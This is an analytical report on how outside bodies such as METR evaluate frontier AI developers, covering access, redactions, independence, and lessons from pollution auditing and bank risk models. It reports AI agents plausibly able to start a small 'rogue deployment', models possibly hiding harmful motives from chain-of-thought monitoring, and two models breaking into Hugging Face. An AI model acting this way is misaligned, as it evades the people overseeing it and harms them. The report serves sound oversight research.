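An outside evaluator could test the model, review the developer's evidence, check whether the developer has followed its own framework, or decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Evaluators now do a good deal of testing and reviewing. They have barely begun to check compliance, and developers still decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold.

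An evaluator that runs its own tests chooses the tasks, the number of attempts and how to treat crashed runs, so the developer has less influence over the score. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both before release. But released products refuse many dangerous requests, so a low score on one of them may reflect the safeguards rather than the model's ability. To get a comparable result, an outside evaluator needs a version that rarely refuses, as OpenAI's own testers have.

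A reviewer examines the developer's evidence rather than testing the model. This can expose mistakes that no test of the model would reveal, such as the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no". But a reviewer who sees one analysis may not know that the developer ran four others.

Checking whether a developer did what it promised is different from assessing risk, since a company can follow its framework and still be dangerous, or break it without much harm. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes a September 2026 pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. Part of their job would be to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". METR's published reviews of Anthropic have mainly dealt with the company's arguments about risk.

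In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, and described its work with those models as informal pilots. Its priority was to develop evaluation methods that a government, a company or another outside body could use.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the state of the science. Accountants can check a company's books because there are agreed rules for keeping them. AI developers, however, do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. An auditor would face this problem with any threshold that depends on a word like "substantially". The auditor could confirm that the chief executive signed the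 determination on time, but would have no way to tell whether it was right.

No outside body makes the determination at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. METR's finding that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the automated-research threshold had no formal effect. METR may well have influenced Anthropic's own determination five days later, but only by persuasion, since the company saw its work before publication.

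### Who gets in

Evaluators differ in who funds them and how they obtain access.

| Evaluator | Kind of body | How it gets access | Recent work | Who publishes the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit funded by donors | Developers invite it | Tests before release, reviews of risk reports, longer assessments inside companies | METR, after any redactions by the developer |
| Apollo Research | Private research organisation | Developers invite it | Sabotage tests of GPT-5.3-Codex; agreement with OpenAI in November 2026 | OpenAI published the sabotage results in its system card |
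| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Agreement with developers | Tests of new models; a partner of METR | The institute and the developers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government body | Agreement with developers | Tests of GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI published a summary in its system card |
| SecureBio | Non-profit specialising in biological risks | Anthropic invited it | Evaluator for Anthropic | The evaluator, under Anthropic's stated approach |
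| Accenture | Commercial consultancy | Anthropic invited it | Evaluator for Anthropic | The evaluator, under Anthropic's stated approach |

None of the six, including the government testers, can delay a release under the developers' frameworks, though governments have other legal powers over companies.

The government bodies are funded by taxes, so they don't depend on the developers' money, but they still need the developers' cooperation to test a model before release. METR takes no cash from the companies it evaluates, but it does accept access to their models and tokens (the units of text by which developers price the use of their models). It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as suppliers, and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months,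 so it is unlikely to close if one company stops providing tokens.

Donations can also create a conflict of interest. Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all donations without conditions, and none came from the companies themselves. Transluce also refuses funding that would give a donor editorial control. Still, over a third of its revenue came from people who work at two of the companies it might criticise, and some of them may be able to give less if their employer's shares fall. Few evaluators' finances are this easy to check, and an organisation with the same donors would look more independent if it disclosed less.

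OpenAI expanded outside access on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September: the same employee-level access that Anthropic had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as its way of honouring the White House Accord, under which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That promise is weaker than Altman's, and OpenAI may well have kept it.

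### How METR's terms at Anthropic changed

METR's work at Anthropic is the best-documented example of how access and control over publication can change, because METR usually describes its terms at the start of a review.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and similar models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman and colleagues described the report as practice for duties that might arise under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

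For that review, METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out an earlier threshold for autonomy. It also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which it expected its judgment to depend, and asked the company to confirm them. In follow-up questions, METR asked, among other things, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic's staff answered some questions in writing and others on calls. METR could not publish the completed checklist.

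METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was about whether Opus 4 could have harmful inclinations that never appeared in its written reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a simple harmful motive might not need to be written down, so it might escape the tests, though METR thought this unlikely.

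The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor problems, and the final version lists three significant and nine minor ones. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems, and METR had added new ones to its list. Because of these fixes, the published report is a poor guide to how well the developer reasons without supervision. Readers can take this into account only because METR gave both sets of numbers.

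The next reviews followed a similar pattern. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, Anthropic again supplied an unredacted report, including five passages withheld from the public, and answered more than two dozen questions. In May, METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied on the staff survey. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the section.

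Anthropic had made no specific redactions in that section, but much of the evidence for its conclusion was not public because the company had left it out. Unlike with the redactions in the pilot, METR did not assess whether this omission was appropriate. Readers can see from a redaction that something is missing, but they have no such signal when a company leaves the evidence out of its report.

The review of another section of the August risk report, on misalignment, had stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, including an improvement to its method,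 but kept all its conclusions.

A veto can mislead the public even if a developer rarely uses it. Suppose METR writes ten reviews, eight favourable and two critical, and the developer blocks one of the critical ones. Readers see nine reviews, eight of them favourable, and do not know that a tenth exists. There is no sign that Anthropic ever blocked a review. But an evaluator that knows about the veto may soften its criticism to get the rest of a review published, and readers could not tell.

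The review came out on 20 October 2026, five days after Anthropic announced much better terms, but METR had agreed to it under the old terms. Under the new ones, described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team would get employee-like access and METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, but that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

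METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, published in November, is the closest thing so far to a trial of this arrangement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

Even this access was less than an employee might have. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR had been at Anthropic for 64 days by the time of the October announcement and stayed for another 14.

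### What Anthropic removed, and why

In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic made small redactions to its own report. They covered technical details of how it filtered its training data and trained its models, how its models differed, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic asked METR to comment on the redactions publicly. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were valid, whether the balance with the public interest was reasonable, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions justified on balance.

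METR asked Anthropic to summarise one group of redactions, which covered how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model and how it differed from Opus 4.1. METR's agreement with the report depended partly on this information. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR some details of how the two newer models differed and an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, but it did not publish the estimate.

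In November 2026 Anthropic removed material from METR's report, this time including most of the best evidence. Anthropic had shown METR material that included its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz particularly regrets the loss of METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the limits that might stop AI from speeding up research any further. METR could report that it had found no clear bottlenecks, but outside experts, who disagree widely on the question, could not examine its reasoning.

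METR reduced the effect of the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to withhold. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of ambiguous evidence.

Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It says it made the November redactions because the evidence could help other developers speed up, which is a better argument for secrecy than most companies have. If AI research is already moving dangerously fast, publishing that evidence could increase the danger. Evaluators can also lose secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen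 a key for using public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Redactions made on the same argument also protect Anthropic's competitive position, and Anthropic decides how much the argument covers. In the pilot, METR gave its own opinion of the redactions. The redaction statement at the start of the November assessment quotes Anthropic's reason without endorsing or disputing it. An independent judgment on each redaction would be valuable here, because readers cannot tell whether the hidden text is a dangerous research secret or an awkward forecast.

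In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations proposed narrower terms in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation organisations including METR and Transluce. The signatories would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety, and would put a time limit on the process. Anthropic could probably have justified many of its November redactions under this rule, because its training methods are intellectual property. But its right to remove "any non-public information" was broader and would also have covered facts that were merely embarrassing.

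The signatories also want evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered communication with a company's board and other oversight bodies, and this condition might matter more. At Anthropic, it would let an evaluator show the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust the unredacted evidence before the chief executive decides. Both bodies would then have a second opinion while it could still change the decision, without anything being revealed to competitors.

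### Four companies at once

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried a different arrangement, studying Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together from 16 February to 16 March. It asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. They also told METR how they used the models and reported some incidents privately. METR ran six benchmarks, four of them its own, and set eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure.

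METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one covering all four. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* records that the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text. METR was in a much weaker position at Anthropic in November, when most of the best evidence stayed private. The difference may be due to the subject, since a company can describe what its agents did wrong without explaining how it trains them.

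METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says the depth of its access let it state these limits without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

With this report, METR also moved from assessing a single model at release to assessing a whole company over a period. METR thinks this is a more promising way to study misalignment, and the events of July support that view. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a test timed for its public launch would have come too late.

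But companies' commitments depend on thresholds, and none of METR's central conclusions was about a company's threshold. METR chose a question that it considered important and could answer. A developer could accept the entire report without having to take any step under its own framework. The report came out on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended, and METR expected stronger rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

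### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges wrote in September that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. He was responding to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place in banks. Bank supervisors work for the state, and a bank cannot make them leave.

His most serious objection is about personal ties. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that many METR employees would fail the independence rules for accountants, who should not audit people they have lived with or dated. He also examines METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded the organisation from which METR split off in 2023. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive,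 Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges writes that METR seems to have mostly cut this tie, but that a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving recently gave METR ten million dollars. He suspects the money was always meant for METR, but admits he cannot prove it.

METR is also small. It had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Six people in an office cannot follow everything such a company does, but they can check a particular claim, such as whether research has doubled in speed, as METR's small team did in 11 weeks. Gyges' objection applies much more strongly to the broader job Amodei described, which includes verifying safety practices and reporting incidents across the company.

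Finally, Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges expects METR's staff to know that they may lose their access if they are too difficult. The signatories of the September letter want to protect evaluators from retaliation, for instance through funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. Anthropic's standard is that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR can meet the financial part more easily than the operational part, because it could survive without Anthropic's tokens but has no substitute for Anthropic's internal data.

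METR's record eases some of these doubts. METR wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it contradicted the impression Anthropic had given in August. An evaluator anxious to please would probably have done neither. But in those two reviews, as in the 2025 pilot, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, so its criticisms did little more than cause the company some embarrassment. METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model it wanted to release was too dangerous. The estimate of doubled progress is also imperfect evidence of METR's independence, since investors might like it.

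Formal rules on conflicts of interest exist but have gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's members for their ties to the industry through donors and former employees. Some of the people involved then pointed him to AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he searched the standard for loopholes.

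The standard's checklist has a question about whether anyone on an evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time, but no specific question about past or future jobs. Scientific journals usually ask about these. PNAS, for example, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman reports that one member of METR's team for the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and that METR could still correctly answer "no" to the checklist's question. He also found that a METR researcher credited in the four-company report had recently left OpenAI, one of the four, and that the report's checklist did not mention this.

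The job talks are more worrying than past employment because a future employer can reward a favourable finding, which a former employer usually cannot do. On such a small team, one person's judgment could affect the result. However, Bak-Coleman found the talks through METR's own disclosures, which went further than its checklist required. Disclosure lets readers discount the result, but they have no good way of knowing by how much. Taking the person off the assessment would have removed the problem.

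AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a developer from controlling an evaluator that assesses its competitor. Bak-Coleman's example of a competitor's stake is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire agreed to assess OpenAI in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

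Stricter rules, such as a four-year exclusion, would further shrink a small field, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working at the companies that build them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would also make evaluators' personal ties matter less, because a second team could run the same test and see whether it gets the same result. Benchmarks are easier to repeat than a judgment like METR's, which combined interviews, private data and several uncertain estimates.

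### How much assurance does this provide?

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage, director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and his colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for comparing such arrangements. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

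METR's 2025 pilot would rank near the bottom of this scale. METR asked good questions, but it relied on Anthropic to complete the checklist truthfully. The November assessment was longer and drew on much more data, which let METR compare sources. If staff exaggerated their productivity in an interview, for example, their claims might not match the benchmark scores. But most of the data still came from Anthropic, which could have deceived METR if it had been determined to, so the assessment probably belongs no higher than the second level.

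Employee-like access is a step towards continuous verification, because evaluators who work in a developer's office for months hear about things they did not know to ask for. Protecting against deception is harder. Evaluators would have to collect important figures themselves, for instance by reading training logs directly, and they would need a right to stay that the developer could not withdraw.

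## Does it matter who chooses and pays the measurer?

METR takes no cash from AI developers but still depends on their invitation. AI evaluators have published too few findings to show whether terms like these bias the results. Better evidence comes from pollution control and banking, where a measurement can also cost the measured party a lot of money. In both fields, researchers have compared the reported figures with more accurate measures.

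### An experiment with pollution auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the category studied here hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its staff needed a new certificate every two years, and it could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports.

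These safeguards did not work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study. Auditors presumably skipped some measurements and made up the readings. The regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

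Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to place about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random, under new audit terms for 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.

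In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the plants that had stayed under the ordinary system, so the researchers could check auditors' honesty under both systems.

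### Readings just below the limit

The results were especially clear for soot and other fine particles from the plants' boilers. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but according to the repeat measurements, 59% of plants exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
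|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| New terms | 39% | 14% |

Economists call such a cluster "bunching", and it is a common sign of manipulation. Someone who invents a reading wants it to pass, but a very low figure might look suspicious. Bunching can also be innocent, if plants clean their emissions just enough to comply or if the regulator set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet. In either case, the repeat measurements would have bunched too, and they did not.

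The repeat measurements also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure just below the limit than to measure and document a very low one. Some auditors therefore probably skipped the measurements and made clean plants look dirtier than they were.

Grok 4.1 Thinking's result was 49% against a limit of 50%, and Anthropic's was 1.97 against a threshold of two. Two figures are too few to show that AI developers' results bunch just below their limits, and people noticed these two because they were so close. Bunching would also be hard to detect, because developers make only a few determinations a year and a threshold defined in words has no exact line for results to cluster under.

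### What the new terms changed

Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit 29% of the time. The new terms reduced that rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new terms still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the repeat measurements found.

Nine audit firms worked under both sets of terms at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more violations at the plants where the new terms applied. The incentives therefore changed how the same firms behaved, rather than just attracting more honest auditors.

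About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new terms were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. The researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine, including the plants' earlier violations, but the size of the effect on pollution is less certain than the change in reporting.

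Almost all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in less than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even if their pollution was reported accurately.

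The experiment cannot show which of the new terms mattered most, because all of them applied to every plant in the treatment group. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each term separately. The researchers doubt that the terms would work alone. If a central pool pays the auditors but plants still choose them, plants can look for a lenient one. If nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can keep a higher fee without doing more work, or accept a bribe from the plant.

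Some separate evidence supports paying auditors by accuracy. Reported pollution at the treated plants had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. All the auditors in the programme became eligible for a bonus at once, so something else happening at the time could have caused the jump.

Evidence on payment also comes from credit ratings, which measure how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. The study is weaker evidence than the results from Gujarat because it was not a randomised experiment, but it bears more directly on payment.

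### Banks that calculate their own risk

An AI developer that tests its own models has even more control over the result than a factory that hires an auditor. Large banks similarly help calculate how much capital they must hold. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mainly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets standards under which riskier loans require more capital.

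Each loan has a risk weight. If a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, a €100 million loan requires €8 million of capital at a weight of 100% and €4 million at 50%. Raising capital is expensive, so a bank saves money when it reports that a loan is safe.

Under the original Basel rules, regulators placed loans in a few broad categories, so a loan to a very safe company could have the same risk weight as a loan to a risky one. The next version, Basel II, let banks estimate some of the risks themselves if a supervisor approved their models. The most important estimate was the probability that a borrower would default within a year. Banks know their borrowers better than regulators do, so using their estimates could have made the rules more accurate. But it also gave banks a reason to underestimate the risk.

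Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German banks after 2007. The banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. Two banks lending to the same company might therefore both estimate its chance of default in the coming year, while only one bank's estimate determined how much capital that bank needed.

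For the same company in the same year, the estimates were 22–29% lower when they affected a bank's capital. At a typical level of risk, this reduced the required capital by 12.5–17.5%. Losses on these loans were similar or higher, so the loans were no safer. Banks also charged similar or higher interest on them, which suggests that the people setting the rates knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the capital required for all the loans under the banks' own models had been based on actual defaults, it would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher.

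The underestimation was worse for loans that banks made in the year after the reform than for those they made in the year before. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system, so the underestimation does not seem to have come from staff lowering old estimates. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Capital requirements also matched actual losses less closely when banks had more discretion over their models.

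In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), Plosser and Santos found a similar bias in the United States. They compared different banks' risk estimates for the same large, jointly made loan at the same time, using data from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Estimates of the probability of default differed by as much as one percentage point, which could change the required capital for a typical loan by about a third.

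The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos controlled for lasting differences between banks, and it was strongest for companies not listed on a stock exchange, where banks have more room for judgment. Both findings are evidence against the possibility that weaker banks are simply more optimistic, which could explain both their low capital and their low estimates. The estimates of banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged. The published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reaches the same conclusions.

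Both of these studies are about loans, where it can take years to find out whether an estimate was right. Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies find out much sooner. They report a "value at risk". In the version regulators use, this is a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has 63 trading days, so a bank with accurate estimates should exceed it 0.63 times per quarter on average.

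Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, checked this for some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. Although the average for the whole period looks good at 0.54, it was only 0.09 in 2002–2006 and rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when accurate figures were most needed.

A crisis can cause unexpected losses at honest banks too, so Begley and colleagues adjusted for conditions affecting all banks in a given quarter and for lasting differences between banks. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its reported value at risk 1.17 more times in the next quarter, more than twice the usual number. Honest banks could still show this pattern if their models got worse just as they lost capital, so the researchers also looked at a threshold in the rules.

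A bank whose losses exceed its reported value at risk five times in a year faces closer supervision and may need more capital. In the next quarter, banks just over this threshold had almost five times as many of these breaches as banks just under it. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank just under the threshold has a strong reason to be careful, while one that has crossed it already faces many of the consequences. A bank's model quality is unlikely to change sharply between the fourth breach and the fifth.

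Banks can lower their reported risk through choices that look technical. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on how banks calculate value at risk, including which simulation method they use and how much past data they include. These choices systematically affected the reported risk, and banks with little capital tended to choose less conservative methods.

### How regulators limited the damage

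Supervisors first tried to find and fix the differences between banks' models. For a 2013 study, the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Arnal and Lannoo (2026) report in *Do Not Blame Basel* that, from a starting capital ratio of 10%, the choice of model would move the ratio by less than one percentage point for 22 of the banks, but could move it by as much as two points in either direction for the outliers.

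Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank reviewed banks' models in the largest project its supervisors had ever carried out. The review produced more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or about 12% for the models it examined. Some of the problems were probably honest mistakes, but the correction was large for models that supervisors had already approved.

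The Basel Committee also limited how much a bank could gain from its own models. Under the "output floor", agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of what they would be under the standard rules. Suppose a bank's own calculation gives €76 billion and the standard rules give €140 billion. The floor is €101.5 billion, so the bank must use that figure. With a capital requirement of 8%, it must hold €8.12 billion instead of €6.08 billion.

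A regulator can apply the floor without proving that anyone biased a model. Once a bank has reached the floor, lower risk estimates no longer reduce the capital it must hold. The disadvantage is that a bank with very safe loans may have to hold more capital than it needs, and has less reason to measure their risk accurately.

The European Union is phasing in the floor, which is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. The United Kingdom plans to apply its version of the new Basel rules from January 2027, according to Eurofi (2026), and the United States has proposed removing most internal models from the calculation. The Federal Reserve was still preparing its final rules on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

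European banks want a weaker output floor, and some officials agree. Wilkes (2026) reports in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor* that France's bank supervisor has called for permanent changes, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands have resisted. Philip Alexander (2026) reports in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* that a senior official at the French supervisor argues the European Central Bank's review and later repairs have already dealt with the differences between models. Arnal and Lannoo reply that large differences remained even after years of intensive supervision. They suspect that many complaints are really about losing a way to hold less capital.

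### How much of this applies to AI?

The evidence from banks suggests that AI developers' measurements may be especially vulnerable to bias. Banks underestimated risk more where they had more discretion and where outsiders could check less, and AI developers have a great deal of discretion. However, banks almost always gain from a low estimate of risk, while AI developers sometimes have reasons to want a high one. The size of the bias in banking, or in Gujarat, therefore cannot be used to estimate the size of the bias in AI.

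Measurements are also much harder to check in AI. An engineering college could repeat an auditor's reading at the same chimney with the same kind of equipment. An outside evaluator with enough access can likewise rerun a developer's test on the same version of a model, but that only checks the score. Researchers have no agreed way to measure dangerous capability itself, so two evaluators could get the same score and still disagree about whether the model had crossed a threshold.

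Banks' estimates are also regularly checked against actual results. Suppose a bank says its losses will exceed its value at risk on 1% of days, but the true rate is 3%. If the days are independent, it has about an 87% chance of five or more breaches in a year of 250 trading days, compared with 11% for a bank whose estimate is accurate, so one year is usually enough to raise suspicion.

Suppose an AI developer says that its models have a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, when the true chance is one in 100. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% likely if the developer were right and 90% likely if it were wrong. After those ten years, we would have almost no evidence about which figure was correct, and we don't want to wait for a catastrophe to find out.

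Some AI thresholds are easier to check against events. If a developer's research has doubled in speed, its later models should improve faster, and outsiders may see this within a year or so. Real cyberattacks also provide some evidence about models' hacking abilities. But this evidence arrives late, and a threshold meant to give early warning has partly failed if people can only confirm afterwards that it was crossed.

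Plosser and Santos's method is promising for AI because it doesn't require waiting for a loss. Several evaluators could independently assess the same model, and comparing their estimates over time would show whether one of them, or the developer, regularly gave lower estimates than the rest. This would not reveal a mistake they all made. Plosser and Santos also warn that when banks know regulators will compare their estimates, they may report what they expect other banks to report. Evaluators would therefore need to submit their results before seeing anyone else's.

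The Gujarat experiment also raises doubts about evaluators who refuse developers' money but still need developers to invite them. If Duflo and colleagues are right that payment from a central pool would not stop plants from shopping for lenient auditors, then refusing payment may not stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. Proposals to pool the funding of AI evaluators have the same weakness if developers can still choose who evaluates them.

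Random assignment would be harder in AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms doing fairly standard work, while few organisations can assess a frontier model, and some of them specialise in one kind of risk. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial auditing, and the same would make sense for AI. An outside body could assign an evaluator to a developer for several years, and the developer could not end the arrangement.

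A version of the output floor might also help by limiting what a developer could gain from a low reading. For example, every model above a certain size could need some basic protections, whatever the developer's own tests showed. But bank regulators could base their floor on a standard method for calculating risk. The closest equivalent in AI is the computing power used to train a model, which is fairly easy to measure but only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

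## How do statistical agencies protect numbers that governments dislike?

Factories and banks have regulators above them, but a government that publishes its own deficit, inflation or employment figures often has nobody above it, even though it has a large stake in them. Inflation affects what it owes on some bonds and pensions, and a weak jobs report can hurt it at an election. In the European Union, a deficit above 3% of gross domestic product can start a procedure that may end in sanctions. The government also employs the people who calculate these numbers, much as an AI developer employs the people who test its models.

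Statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, and most governments have accepted rules meant to keep ministers out of the calculation of official statistics. Cases in Greece, Argentina and the United States show how well those rules work when a government strongly dislikes a number.

### What the rules require

The most widely accepted rules are the United Nations' *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, which European statisticians first adopted in 1991 and the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2014. Under them, agencies choose their methods on strictly professional grounds. The European Statistics Code of Practice, first published in 2005, is more detailed. In the United States, the White House budget office issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 1 in 2014, which requires statistical agencies to be objective and their parent departments to support that objectivity. The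 UK Statistics Authority, which began work in 2008, answers to Parliament rather than to a minister.

Legal protection came late in Europe. In *Ensuring the Professional Independence of European Statistics*, O'Hanlon (2026), a former head of Ireland's statistics office, recalls that the system relied mainly on "gentlemen's agreements" before 1997. A 1992 study found that only half the countries had any law on independence.

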